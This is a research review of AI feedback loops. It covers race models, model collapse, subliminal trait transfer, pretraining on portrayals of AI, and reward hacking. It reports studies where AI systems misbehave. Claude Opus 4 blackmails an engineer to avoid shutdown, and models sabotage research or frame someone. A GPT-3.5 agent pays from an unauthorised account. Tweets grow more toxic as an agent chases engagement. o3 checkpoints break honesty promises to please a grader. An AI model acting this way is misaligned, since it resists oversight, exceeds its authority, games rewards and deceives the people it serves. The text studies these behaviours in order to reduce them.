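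Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the prospect of catastrophe does not restrain two players who are already racing, however bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose that the prize is worth 10, there is a 20% chance of ruin whoever deploys first, and each player loses 100 if ruin occurs. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and letting the rival go first is worth −20. If each player would instead lose 1,000, the values are −192 and −200. Going first is better by 8 in both cases, because the expected loss from ruin is the same whoever deploys first. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which widens as the loss from ruin grows.

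The cancellation requires that waiting does nothing to reduce the risk. If waiting lowered the chance of ruin from 20% to 15%, perhaps because the rival would feel less hurried and test for longer, waiting would be worth −150 when the loss from ruin is 1,000, and the player would wait. In this example, a player should wait whenever the loss from ruin exceeds 160. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint can be stable if the players choose it before the race starts and the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan proposes sharing the prize or making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage. Tan argues that the threat of liability could deter a company even if it doubts that any court would survive a catastrophe to collect, because the company cannot know beforehand whether a failure would be total.

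### Strategies that spread by imitation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models how safe and unsafe ways of developing AI spread through a population of developers. Two developers race over many steps. A safe developer pays a small cost at every step. An unsafe one pays nothing and works *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has won. The first to finish takes a large prize, and developers who finish together split it. A developer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy its rival's last move. Developers tend to adopt the strategies of those who earn more.

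In a short race, the prize matters far more than anything earned along the way. Two safe developers each get half of it. Two unsafe ones each get half with probability 1 − *p*, but *s* times as quickly. If earnings count per unit of time, both do better by being safe when 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

Safety spreads only if it also pays in a population where half the developers are unsafe. There a safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, each multiplied by *s*(1 − *p*). Safety therefore earns more when ½ > 1½ × *s*(1 − *p*), or

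*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, these thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off if they were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway, so regulation helps. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and leaves developers better off, so a rule against it does harm.

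In long races, the earnings at each step matter more than a distant prize, so safe strategies usually take over. In some conditions, though, the developers would gain from taking more risks.

The claim that regulation can do harm in a short race depends on how speed is valued in the model, where finishing in two thirds of the time counts as 1.5 times the benefit. If a prize were worth the same whenever it came, two safe developers would do better than two unsafe ones at almost any level of risk. The claim also depends on measuring welfare as the average payoff among developers. Han and colleagues show that the thresholds stay the same if the developers share the damage from a setback, but damage to everyone else would be a further reason to regulate.

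Regulators rarely know *p* or *s*, so a rule that works without them would be valuable. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing every unsafe developer reduces harmful carelessness but also discourages risks worth taking. Punishing only developers who break a voluntary promise to be safe also reduces harmful carelessness, and it mostly avoids discouraging worthwhile risks. However, this rule still requires someone to detect the broken promises.

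In their 2026 review, Han and colleagues say that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races, although several advanced AI systems might coexist, and that few researchers have tried to quantify the effects of regulation. They also warn against applying models of the nuclear arms race to AI. Many of the worst risks from advanced AI may fall first on its developers and their immediate users, whereas a nuclear arsenal is less likely to cause an accidental catastrophe for the country that owns it.

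Agent-based simulation could make these games more realistic by giving each company its own size, funding, decision rules and view of its rivals. Language models could play the companies and regulators, so researchers wouldn't have to write rules for every situation. But a language model's decisions as a chief executive may reflect what people have written about arms races more than what executives do. Before relying on these simulations, researchers would have to test the model on company decisions too recent to be in its training data, giving it the facts the company had at the time and checking whether its choice matches the company's.

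### Public harm and regulation as stocks and flows

Game theorists usually treat regulation as external to their models. A system dynamics model can include it in a feedback loop in which AI causes harm, harm makes the public angry, and public anger leads to rules that slow AI down.

A research team built a model of this kind in 2026 for activists and policymakers. Its lowest layer contains AI capability, safety research and the market. These affect a middle layer of present and expected harms, which affects a top layer where activists, industry and politicians shape the rules. The model includes both the research loop and the safety-research loop. In the model, activists speed up the regulatory response to harms, and companies that profit from AI slow it down.

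The team began by writing plain-English stories about how AI affects society. Some members looked for evidence for and against each story while others mapped how the stories connected. The team included a quantity in the model only if it helped complete a loop in one of the important stories and was relevant to rules that limit capability. When a simulation gave an implausible result, the team reconsidered the logic behind it. This helps catch mistakes, but it also means the model isn't independent evidence for what its builders already found plausible.

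Two equations capture the central contest between growth and restraint. Let *C* be capability and *L* the part of it that rules and safeguards hold back. Then

d*C*/d*t* = *a*(*C* − *L*) and d*L*/d*t* = *k*(*C* − *L*)

In this model, only the capability that institutions have not restrained, *C* − *L*, feeds further growth. Each month, capability *C* grows by a fraction *a* of this gap and restraint *L* grows by a fraction *k* of it, so the gap grows at rate *a* − *k*. Suppose *C* starts at 100, *L* starts at 0 and *a* is 10% a month. If *k* is 20%, capability levels off at 200, and if *k* is 12%, it levels off at 600. If *k* is 10%, capability rises by 10 a month indefinitely, and if *k* is lower, it grows exponentially. Capability therefore levels off only if *k* is greater than *a*, and the starting values affect only the scale.

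Delay makes the gap harder to control. With *a* at 10% and *k* at 20%, institutions that respond to the gap as it was three months ago still bring it under control. If their information is more than about six months old, the equations produce ever larger swings between rules that are too loose and rules that are too strict, as with Wiener's rudder. A law that only requires companies to report incidents promptly shortens this delay, so it could matter more than it seems to.

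The model's builders acknowledge that its output depends entirely on their assumptions and that combining so many uncertain claims makes the result somewhat arbitrary. Every quantity runs from 0 to 1, and many of the assumptions fail when capability reaches 1, which stands for AGI. The model represents incidents as a smooth average rate, although public anger usually follows a few shocking events. The builders had not yet varied the parameters systematically to find out which results still hold.

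In Tan's model, smaller disasters don't slow anyone down, because the prize still goes to whoever is first, but in the system dynamics model they bring about regulation. The two models differ over whether a government can impose rules on all the racers. A national regulator can do that when the rivals are companies in one country, but not when they are states.

### The investment link

Revenue pays for computing power, computing power makes better models possible, and better models bring in more revenue. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models this link between two competing groups of countries. The model tracks the leader's advantage in technology (*x*), hardware (*h*) and income (*y*), all as logarithms. When hardware limits how much AI each side can use, and any temporary head start has ended, the equations are

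d*x*/d*t* = *λ*<sub>*x*</sub>*x* + *βh*

d*h*/d*t* = *λ*<sub>*h*</sub>*h* + *μy*

Both *λ*s are negative if leads fade as rivals catch up. *β* measures how much technology improves through use, and *μ* measures how strongly extra income increases hardware.

If investment adjusts quickly, the lead grows when *βμ* > *λ*<sub>*x*</sub>(*λ*<sub>*h*</sub> + *μ*), even though both leads would fade on their own. For example, if the technology lead fades at 15% a year (*λ*<sub>*x*</sub> = 0.15) and the hardware lead at 20% (*λ*<sub>*h*</sub> = 0.2), *β* must exceed 0.45 when *μ* = 0.1 and 7.65 when *μ* = 0.004.

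Sytsma's range for *μ* is 0.003 to 0.1, which means spending 0.3% to 10% of national income on AI hardware. The bottom of the range is based on cloud infrastructure spending of $102.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, about 0.4% of world output on an annual basis. The top represents a mobilisation like that of a major war. Nobody has data on *β*, so Sytsma's range for it is 0 to 1. Given these figures for how fast leads fade, the investment loop could not run away at the 2025 level of spending for any *β* in that range, but it easily could in a mobilisation.

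Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters. In about half of them, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In 96% of those cases, *λ*<sub>*x*</sub> was positive, meaning that AI improved itself and a technology lead fed its own growth. Sytsma drew *λ*<sub>*x*</sub> evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about 2,500 runs should have had a positive value. Roughly 78% of those ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the other runs.

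The overall figure of one half therefore comes mostly from the chosen range. The upper end of that range depends on guesses that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up stays unavailable to rivals. If only a tenth stayed unavailable, the upper end would be about 0.2 instead of 0.5. The comparison between 78% and 5% is more useful because it shows which parameter researchers most need to measure.

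That parameter also determines which policies work. Sytsma simulated a follower that waits until the leader is five times as rich and then restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research. Medium-strength restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases without self-improving AI but only 6% of the cases with it. Sytsma assumes that developers have solved alignment, so the model can estimate how strong the incentive to race might be but not how dangerous the race is.

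Calibrating the same link for a company would take three numbers. Suppose that a 10% rise in revenue leads the company to buy 8% more computing power, that this improves its models by 4% on some agreed scale, and that the improvement raises revenue by 5%. The loop gain is 0.5, so the initial 10% rise eventually becomes 20%. Company filings can supply data for the first number (revenue and spending on computing), but not for the other two. Even the first number is hard to estimate, because investors may pay for chips based on the revenue they expect in three years. Spending and revenue may then rise together although current revenue caused none of the spending. A researcher would need something that changed revenue without changing those expectations, such as a sudden movement in exchange rates.

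### What such models are good for

Critics are largely right that these models only return what their builders put in. If a modeller assumes that safety slows a team down and that the first team takes everything, the teams in the model will cut safety. Getting the same result from a hundred variations on those assumptions does not provide a hundred separate pieces of evidence that real companies behave this way. Precise numbers can also make a modeller's guess look like a measurement.

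The defence of such models is that writing one forces people to state assumptions they would otherwise leave vague, and shows which assumptions affect the answer. For example, people who disagree about whether an AI company should slow down alone often argue about how terrible a catastrophe would be. In Tan's model, the severity matters only if one company's caution lowers the total risk, so they would do better to argue about how rivals respond.

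This defence works only if modellers vary their assumptions and somebody then measures the ones that matter. Researchers could begin with the claim in *Racing to the Precipice* that a leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. They could use records of how long each company tested its AI models before release to check whether testing got shorter as the gap between the leading models narrowed. Better testing tools and finding fewer faults can also shorten tests, so researchers would have to allow for both.

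## Experiments on models trained on the output of earlier models

The training-data loop is the easiest of the six to run in a laboratory. A researcher trains a model, has it generate text, trains a second model on that text and repeats. Some experiments test whether models get worse over the generations, and others test whether models pass on traits, such as a liking for cats or a readiness to deceive. The experiments use either very small models over several generations or larger models over a single generation.

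### Model collapse

The best-known experiment is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) in the articles, the model then generated the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and continued up to a ninth generation. They ran the whole experiment five times.

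When Shumailov and colleagues gave the original model a passage about medieval church towers, it went on writing about churches. Given the same passage, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with a few passages that it would never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse. In its early stage, models lose the rare parts of the original data, and by its late stage their output has little variety and hardly resembles that data.

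The models degraded less than the repetitive output about jackrabbits suggests. According to *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), in the 2023 version of Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, the models' perplexity on real articles (which is higher when a model predicts text less well) rose and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly. Those runs also went through the data ten times instead of five, so the real articles may not explain the whole difference.

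### Why rare cases vanish first

Suppose a collection has 100 stories, of which 89 are about dogs, ten about cats and one about a heron. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 100 new stories, picking each topic at random in those proportions. The chance that none of them is about a heron is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. The chance that none is about a cat is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 38,000.

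If the researcher discards the old stories and the new ones don't mention herons, no later model can learn about herons. If some of the new stories do mention them, there is a similar risk of losing herons in the next round. The chance that they have disappeared by the tenth generation is over 80%. Cats last much longer, but they can also disappear permanently, so eventually only one topic remains. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. Real networks also make mistakes that the perfect model doesn't, which can speed up or slow down the loss of topics.

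If the researcher instead keeps the 100 original stories and adds each new batch to them, the heron story always stays in the collection. If the first model writes nothing about herons, the second model learns from 200 stories that include one about a heron, and it has a 39% chance of writing at least one more. The share of heron stories can rise or fall, but it can't reach zero.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two procedures: replacing the training data with each model's output, and adding that output to the existing data. The language models had 9 million to 125 million weights, and the starting data were TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories totalling about 470 million tokens. Each generation was trained from scratch. Error on the original kind of story rose with every generation when the data were replaced, but stayed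 the same or fell when the new stories were added.

Keeping the old data also gives later models more data, which could have explained the result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues checked this by replacing the old data with ever larger sets of new stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the old data mattered, not just the quantity of data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment were already synthetic.

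Keeping old data worked less well in a similar experiment with pictures of faces, where it slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The later models still produced both men and women but seemed to stop producing glasses and other accessories, much as the heron example would suggest.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for a simple case, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replace old, every generation adds the same amount of squared error. If data accumulate, generation *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the training set, so its noise adds only 1/*i*² as much. The total is then

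1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64

The table gives each model's squared error relative to the first model's. The last column uses the same formula for the case where a developer collects an equal amount of new human data each time, assuming the dataset is large compared with the number of quantities to fit.

| Generation | Synthetic data replace the old | Synthetic data accumulate | Human data accumulate |
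|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Accumulating data therefore keeps the error from growing without limit, but the extra synthetic data do not reduce it here. Extra human data would have reduced it a hundredfold by the last row.

### What later work has settled

The last two columns of the table help explain why the literature still seems to contradict itself. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% can halt progress. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that collapse is avoidable, but they use "collapse" to mean error that keeps growing, while Dohmatob's result is about models that stop improving as they get more data. A developer whose result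 matches the third column instead of the fourth has lost the benefit of more data but still has a working model. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, two groups looked at the same graph, in which a face generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, but the other disagreed because it had stopped rising.

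Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic loss of quality is unlikely, because companies keep their old data and improve their filters. They also calculate how long total collapse would take in a version of the heron example where new data do replace old. The number of generations is proportional to the size of the dataset, so with the roughly one quadrillion tokens of text that may be available, developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything. But a rare topic doesn't have to wait for total collapse. A fact that appears once in the data can vanish in the first round, however large the dataset is. Schaeffer and colleagues do expect models to lose some rare material, and say that nobody knows how much or how fast. (Several of them also worked on the accumulation experiments, so this is not a neutral review, but the concession goes against their general argument.)

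The type of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary web text with web pages that a model had rephrased and with "textbooks" that a model had written from keywords or outlines. The study trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion weights on as many as 200 billion tokens. Models trained only on rephrased pages did about as well as models trained only on web text, at least at the sizes tested, while those trained only on textbooks did clearly worse. Mixtures gave the best results. When there was plenty of data, models trained on one third rephrased pages and two thirds web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on web text.

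A rephrased page keeps much of what its human author knew, while a textbook written from a keyword contains only what the model can supply about that keyword. This is probably why *It's All Training* (2026) could report good results with no ordinary web text. Its dataset of nearly 80 billion tokens consists of questions, reasoning and answers that models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million weights trained on this dataset scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia itself and the other on educational documents, even after those two had received extra training in answering questions. It lagged well behind some other small models on tests of broad web knowledge, as one would expect if the articles never contained the rare material.

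A small version of collapse also occurred while that dataset was being built. When a single large model received a rotating set of instructions, its questions converged on a few phrasings and formats. Choosing each question's type, difficulty, style and supposed user at random, outside the model, fixed this.

The mathematical model in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In it, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its sources are not themselves drifting. A closed chain of models has no such stable source. It is now largely settled that synthetic data need not be harmful if something outside the chain keeps supplying information. How much rare knowledge large models lose over many generations is still open, since Kang and colleagues and *It's All Training* each tested only one generation.

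### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can get better at its work from one generation to the next and still inherit an unwanted trait. For alignment, this may be more dangerous than a model whose output degrades into nonsense, because a developer would notice the nonsense.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues tested whether a trait can pass from one model to another through unrelated data, an effect they call subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, which never mentioned cats. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and producing answers like "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and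 researchers have also found it in smaller open models, including a Qwen model from Alibaba with 7 billion weights and a Gemma model from Google with 4 billion.

Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could also pass from a teacher model to a student trained on numbers the teacher generated, but only if both started from the same model or a very similar one.

A toy case makes the condition easier to understand. Imagine a model in which one weight affects both how often it mentions cats and, very slightly, how often it writes the digit 7. The teacher is a copy in which this weight is higher, so its sequences contain a few extra 7s. When a second copy trains on those sequences, the easiest way to match them is to raise the same weight, and the cats come along with the 7s. In a model with a different starting point, the digit 7 depends on other weights that have nothing to do with cats.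 (In a real network, such links are spread over a very large number of weights.)

If this is roughly right, filtering the text cannot remove the trait, because nothing in the sequences is recognisably about cats. The condition also limits where the effect can occur. It could matter when a company uses a model's output to train another copy of the same base model, which is convenient, but it should matter much less when a web crawler collects text by many models from different companies.

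The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests a tighter limit on the effect. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. If the effect in open models depends on LoRA, it may be weak evidence about pretraining, which adjusts all the weights. Whether the same explanation applies to the OpenAI models is unclear, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. A developer who fine-tunes a model on output from its sibling should still test the resulting model for the sibling's faults instead of relying on a check of the data.

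### Descriptions of AI that come true

Traits can also pass through text that describes them openly. If novels, news reports and safety research mostly portray AI systems as deceptive, a model trained on this text may learn to treat deception as normal behavior for an AI system. People would then write about the new model's deceptions, and those accounts would enter its successor's training data.

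Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the first half of this loop in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they removed text about AI, which was about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice. These documents made up about 1% of the total. In one set the systems behave badly, and in the other they behave well and the text explains why they rejected the alternative.

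The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Articles and podcasts were the source of 2,671 scenarios, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column covers the article and podcast scenarios after post-training (further training on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers), with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

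| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | above 9% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | between 9% and 34% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two models with added documents, because they received the same kind and amount of text and differed only in how the AI systems it described behaved. They are 42 points apart on the article scenarios and 34 points apart on the textbook ones, so the models did not simply memorise the right answers. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of scenarios, and both use the same two-choice format. Preferring the nicer of two written options also doesn't show that a model would behave well over a week of unsupervised work, which models of this size can't do.

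The result for the model trained without text about AI is harder to interpret. It might make fewer misaligned choices because it was trained on fewer stories about evil machines, or because it has not learned why an AI system would avoid being switched off. Tice and colleagues think it probably has not learned about such considerations. If so, it may make more misaligned choices once it does.

This experiment found only weak evidence for the harmful version of the loop. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points on the article scenarios and not at all on the textbook ones. After post-training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen plenty of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. However, when they added the bad examples only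 late in training, some of the harm persisted.

### "Teaching Claude Why"

Anthropic has used the same mechanism on its own models. In one of its tests, a fictional company is about to shut down an AI system that has access to emails revealing an engineer's affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. They argue that, in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the scenarios when the AI system in it had a name other than Claude.

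If models learned the story from pretraining text, training them on different text should change it. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, then on ordinary chat transcripts. They trained the comparison model without the documents. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation.

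Other data worked better still. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). Training on thousands of similar scenarios in which the model did the right thing reduced this only to 15%. When the model's answers also explained the values behind the choice, the rate fell to 3%. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a much smaller dataset in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. That model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests, so it had probably learned more than how to pass these three.

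Claude produced most of this material. For the advice dataset, it drafted a user's problem, answered it, and rewrote the answer after being given the relevant part of the constitution. Leaving out the rewrite made the resulting model misbehave 19 times as often. In this training-data loop, one model's output makes its successor better behaved. The loop works for the same reason that rephrased web pages do. The constitution adds information that the model's first answer lacked.

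Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The documents are only part of the reason, because Anthropic changed many things at once and trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. The test has also become part of the feedback loop. Anthropic published it in 2025 and many people wrote about it, so later models' training data may include text that identifies the scenario as a test and gives the right answer. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using models whose pretraining ended before the test was published, but it may affect the perfect scores of newer models.

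### Whether the effect survives later training

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, most of the influence of pretraining text survived post-training. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI led the model trained on ordinary text by 36 points before post-training and 25 points afterwards, with the models instructed to behave well. The gap narrowed because post-training improved the model trained on ordinary text. A model trained on a tenth as many of the documents about well-behaved AI, only at the very end of its base training, came within about two points of the one trained on them throughout. Adding the documents lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

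Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which companies now rely on heavily. Kutasov and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model. They prepared four versions, three of which had been trained on constitution documents, and rewarded all four for avoiding harm. All four improved, and the versions that started out better aligned remained better aligned.

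That result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the rewards pushed in the same direction as the documents. A harder test would reward a model for finishing coding tasks even when it cheats. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in such an environment. Whether a model is affected by what it has read is a separate question from how far selection by tests and rewards can override that effect.

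### The distance from the real loop

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages open to crawlers contained AI-generated text in August 2026, and the share was growing faster each year. Models trained on web data can therefore learn from the output of earlier models. But in most of the collapse experiments, everything a model writes goes into the next dataset, while on the web two groups of people intervene.

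The first is whoever decides what to publish. *Technohybridism* (2026) treats this as the main difference between the closed loop in the laboratory and the open loop in society, where people and institutions select what lasts. Their choices can preserve or eliminate rare things. If people are three times as likely to publish a heron story as any other, the share of heron stories rises from 1% to about 3% in one round. People may also prefer to share a chatbot's strangest outbursts, as they did with Sydney, and text on the web will then make AI systems look worse than they are.

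Developers then filter the data they collect. They can discard obvious nonsense, and they still have text from before 2022. But detectors of AI text also flag some pages that people wrote. If they flag unusual human writing more often than ordinary writing, a filter meant to prevent collapse would remove the rare material that developers most need to keep. Such a filter would also miss text by people who have picked up a chatbot's phrases and use them in their own writing.

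*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points out that models learn from one another's text as well as their own, and that researchers have done little work on the long-term effects. Mixing text from different companies' models should weaken subliminal learning, which requires the models to share a starting point, but it could also spread faults from one company's models to other companies' models.

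The experiments on descriptions of AI measured how training text changes a model, but not how the model's behaviour changes what people write. The loop gain depends on both. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, misaligned choices rose by six points when about 1% of the training text was about misbehaving AI. If the effect depends on the share of text, the same rise in a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 was, would take 150 billion tokens of such text, the length of about 1.5 million novels. For the loop to sustain itself, the six-point rise would have to lead people to write that much new text about misbehaving AI before the next model is trained, and the effect would have to survive post-training, which it did not in this experiment. A gain anywhere near 1 therefore looks unlikely by this route. However, Tice and colleagues leave open the possibility that a fixed number of documents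 is enough however large the dataset is. In that case, about 5.5 billion tokens, the amount they used, would be enough.

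## Experiments on tests, rewards and self-revision

The training-data loop takes months to complete, but other loops are much shorter. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, may post a message, read the reactions and take them into account when writing its next message. Its behaviour can drift within an afternoon, even though its weights don't change. The selection loop takes longer because it changes the weights.

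### Side effects that grow without any training

Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, a dissertation that includes a 2024 study, defines in-context reward hacking as an increase in both an agent's score on its goal and the harm it does, from the start of its work to the end. This usually happens because the goal leaves out something its author took for granted. For example, someone might give an agent the goal of getting attention on Twitter without specifying that it shouldn't insult people.

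In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote a tweet about a news story in the voice of an outlet such as Fox News or MSNBC. It then repeatedly revised the best tweet so far to make it more engaging, for 11 rounds. GPT-3.5 played the audience, and a separate program rated how toxic each tweet was. Averaged over 100 stories, engagement and toxicity both rose. For a story about a deadly crowd crush in South Korea, the first tweet called the news tragic and asked for prayers, while the last blamed the country's leaders and warned readers that their own city could be next.

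Pan calls this output refinement, because the agent keeps reworking its own output. In policy refinement, the agent changes its approach after an error. For example, a GPT-3.5 agent had to send $332 to John, but the account held too little money. The agent tried to add $1,000 and got another error. It then looked up the user's other accounts and paid John from one of them without the user's authorisation.

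Pan tested policy refinement on 144 simulated tasks in which tools failed up to three times. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recovered from errors, but their breaches of the user's constraints became more severe as the errors mounted. However, the measure of success is a running total that adds tasks with one, two and three errors to those with none, so it could not have fallen whatever the agents did. The breaches might also come late in a task simply because that is when the agents transfer money. A further experiment is more convincing because it changed only how often tool calls failed on the same tasks. GPT-3.5 committed more violations when the calls failed more often.

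The obvious remedies did not work well. Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxic tweets weakened the effect but did not remove it, and in the Claude 3 family the larger models wrote more engaging but also more toxic tweets. Stopping an agent from rereading its own posts would not be enough either. When Pan had four agents compete, each starting from the most engaging tweet any of them had written in the last round, toxicity rose again.

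These models are old, the audience was a language model, and every prompt asked for more engagement, so real accounts may well drift more slowly. But Pan reports that feedback loops have since caused misalignment in real products, including xAI's chatbot Grok and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In the Twitter experiment, the rise in toxicity was statistically detectable only after several rounds, so a developer who tests one answer at a time would miss it. The drift ends when the agent starts over, unless it keeps a memory or later models train on its posts.

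### Pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning can make a similar fault permanent. During training, an automated process called a grader scores the model's answers. A model can get top marks by trying to do what its developers want, or by working out what the grader will reward and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, so nobody can tell them apart.

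Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The team, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides. One copy learned that graders prefer double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then uses more double quotation marks than the second, the model is siding with the grader. (They chose matters of style because there is no right answer that could pull the model one way.)

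The researchers could have stated these preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might have disbelieved them or suspected a test. They also needed two opposing preferences. In an earlier version, the documents described only one party's wishes, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about an invented European law on code style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

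The measure compares how often each copy shows a feature:

gap = logit(rate if the grader wants it) − logit(rate if the grader opposes it)

Here logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. The researchers use odds because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. To check the method, they trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short coding tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each version was trained to please.

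They then applied it to checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest but can finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table gives the share of promises the model broke and, in the last column, the gap those shares imply.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
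|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was given any documents, so the documents about a grader who rewards finishing the task did not cause this behavior. The documents about a grader who rewards honesty made it keep its promise, so its honesty depended on what it expected to score well.

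Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while choices between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. This suggests that the rise is specific to the grader and not just a result of late checkpoints absorbing documents better. In a separate experiment, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

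The result comes from one company's training run and may not generalise. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo 3 had too little of this training, or its tasks gave fewer clues about how the grader worked. Either explanation would tell developers which part of their training to change. The o3 checkpoints also had no safety training, so the numbers do not describe the model that OpenAI released.

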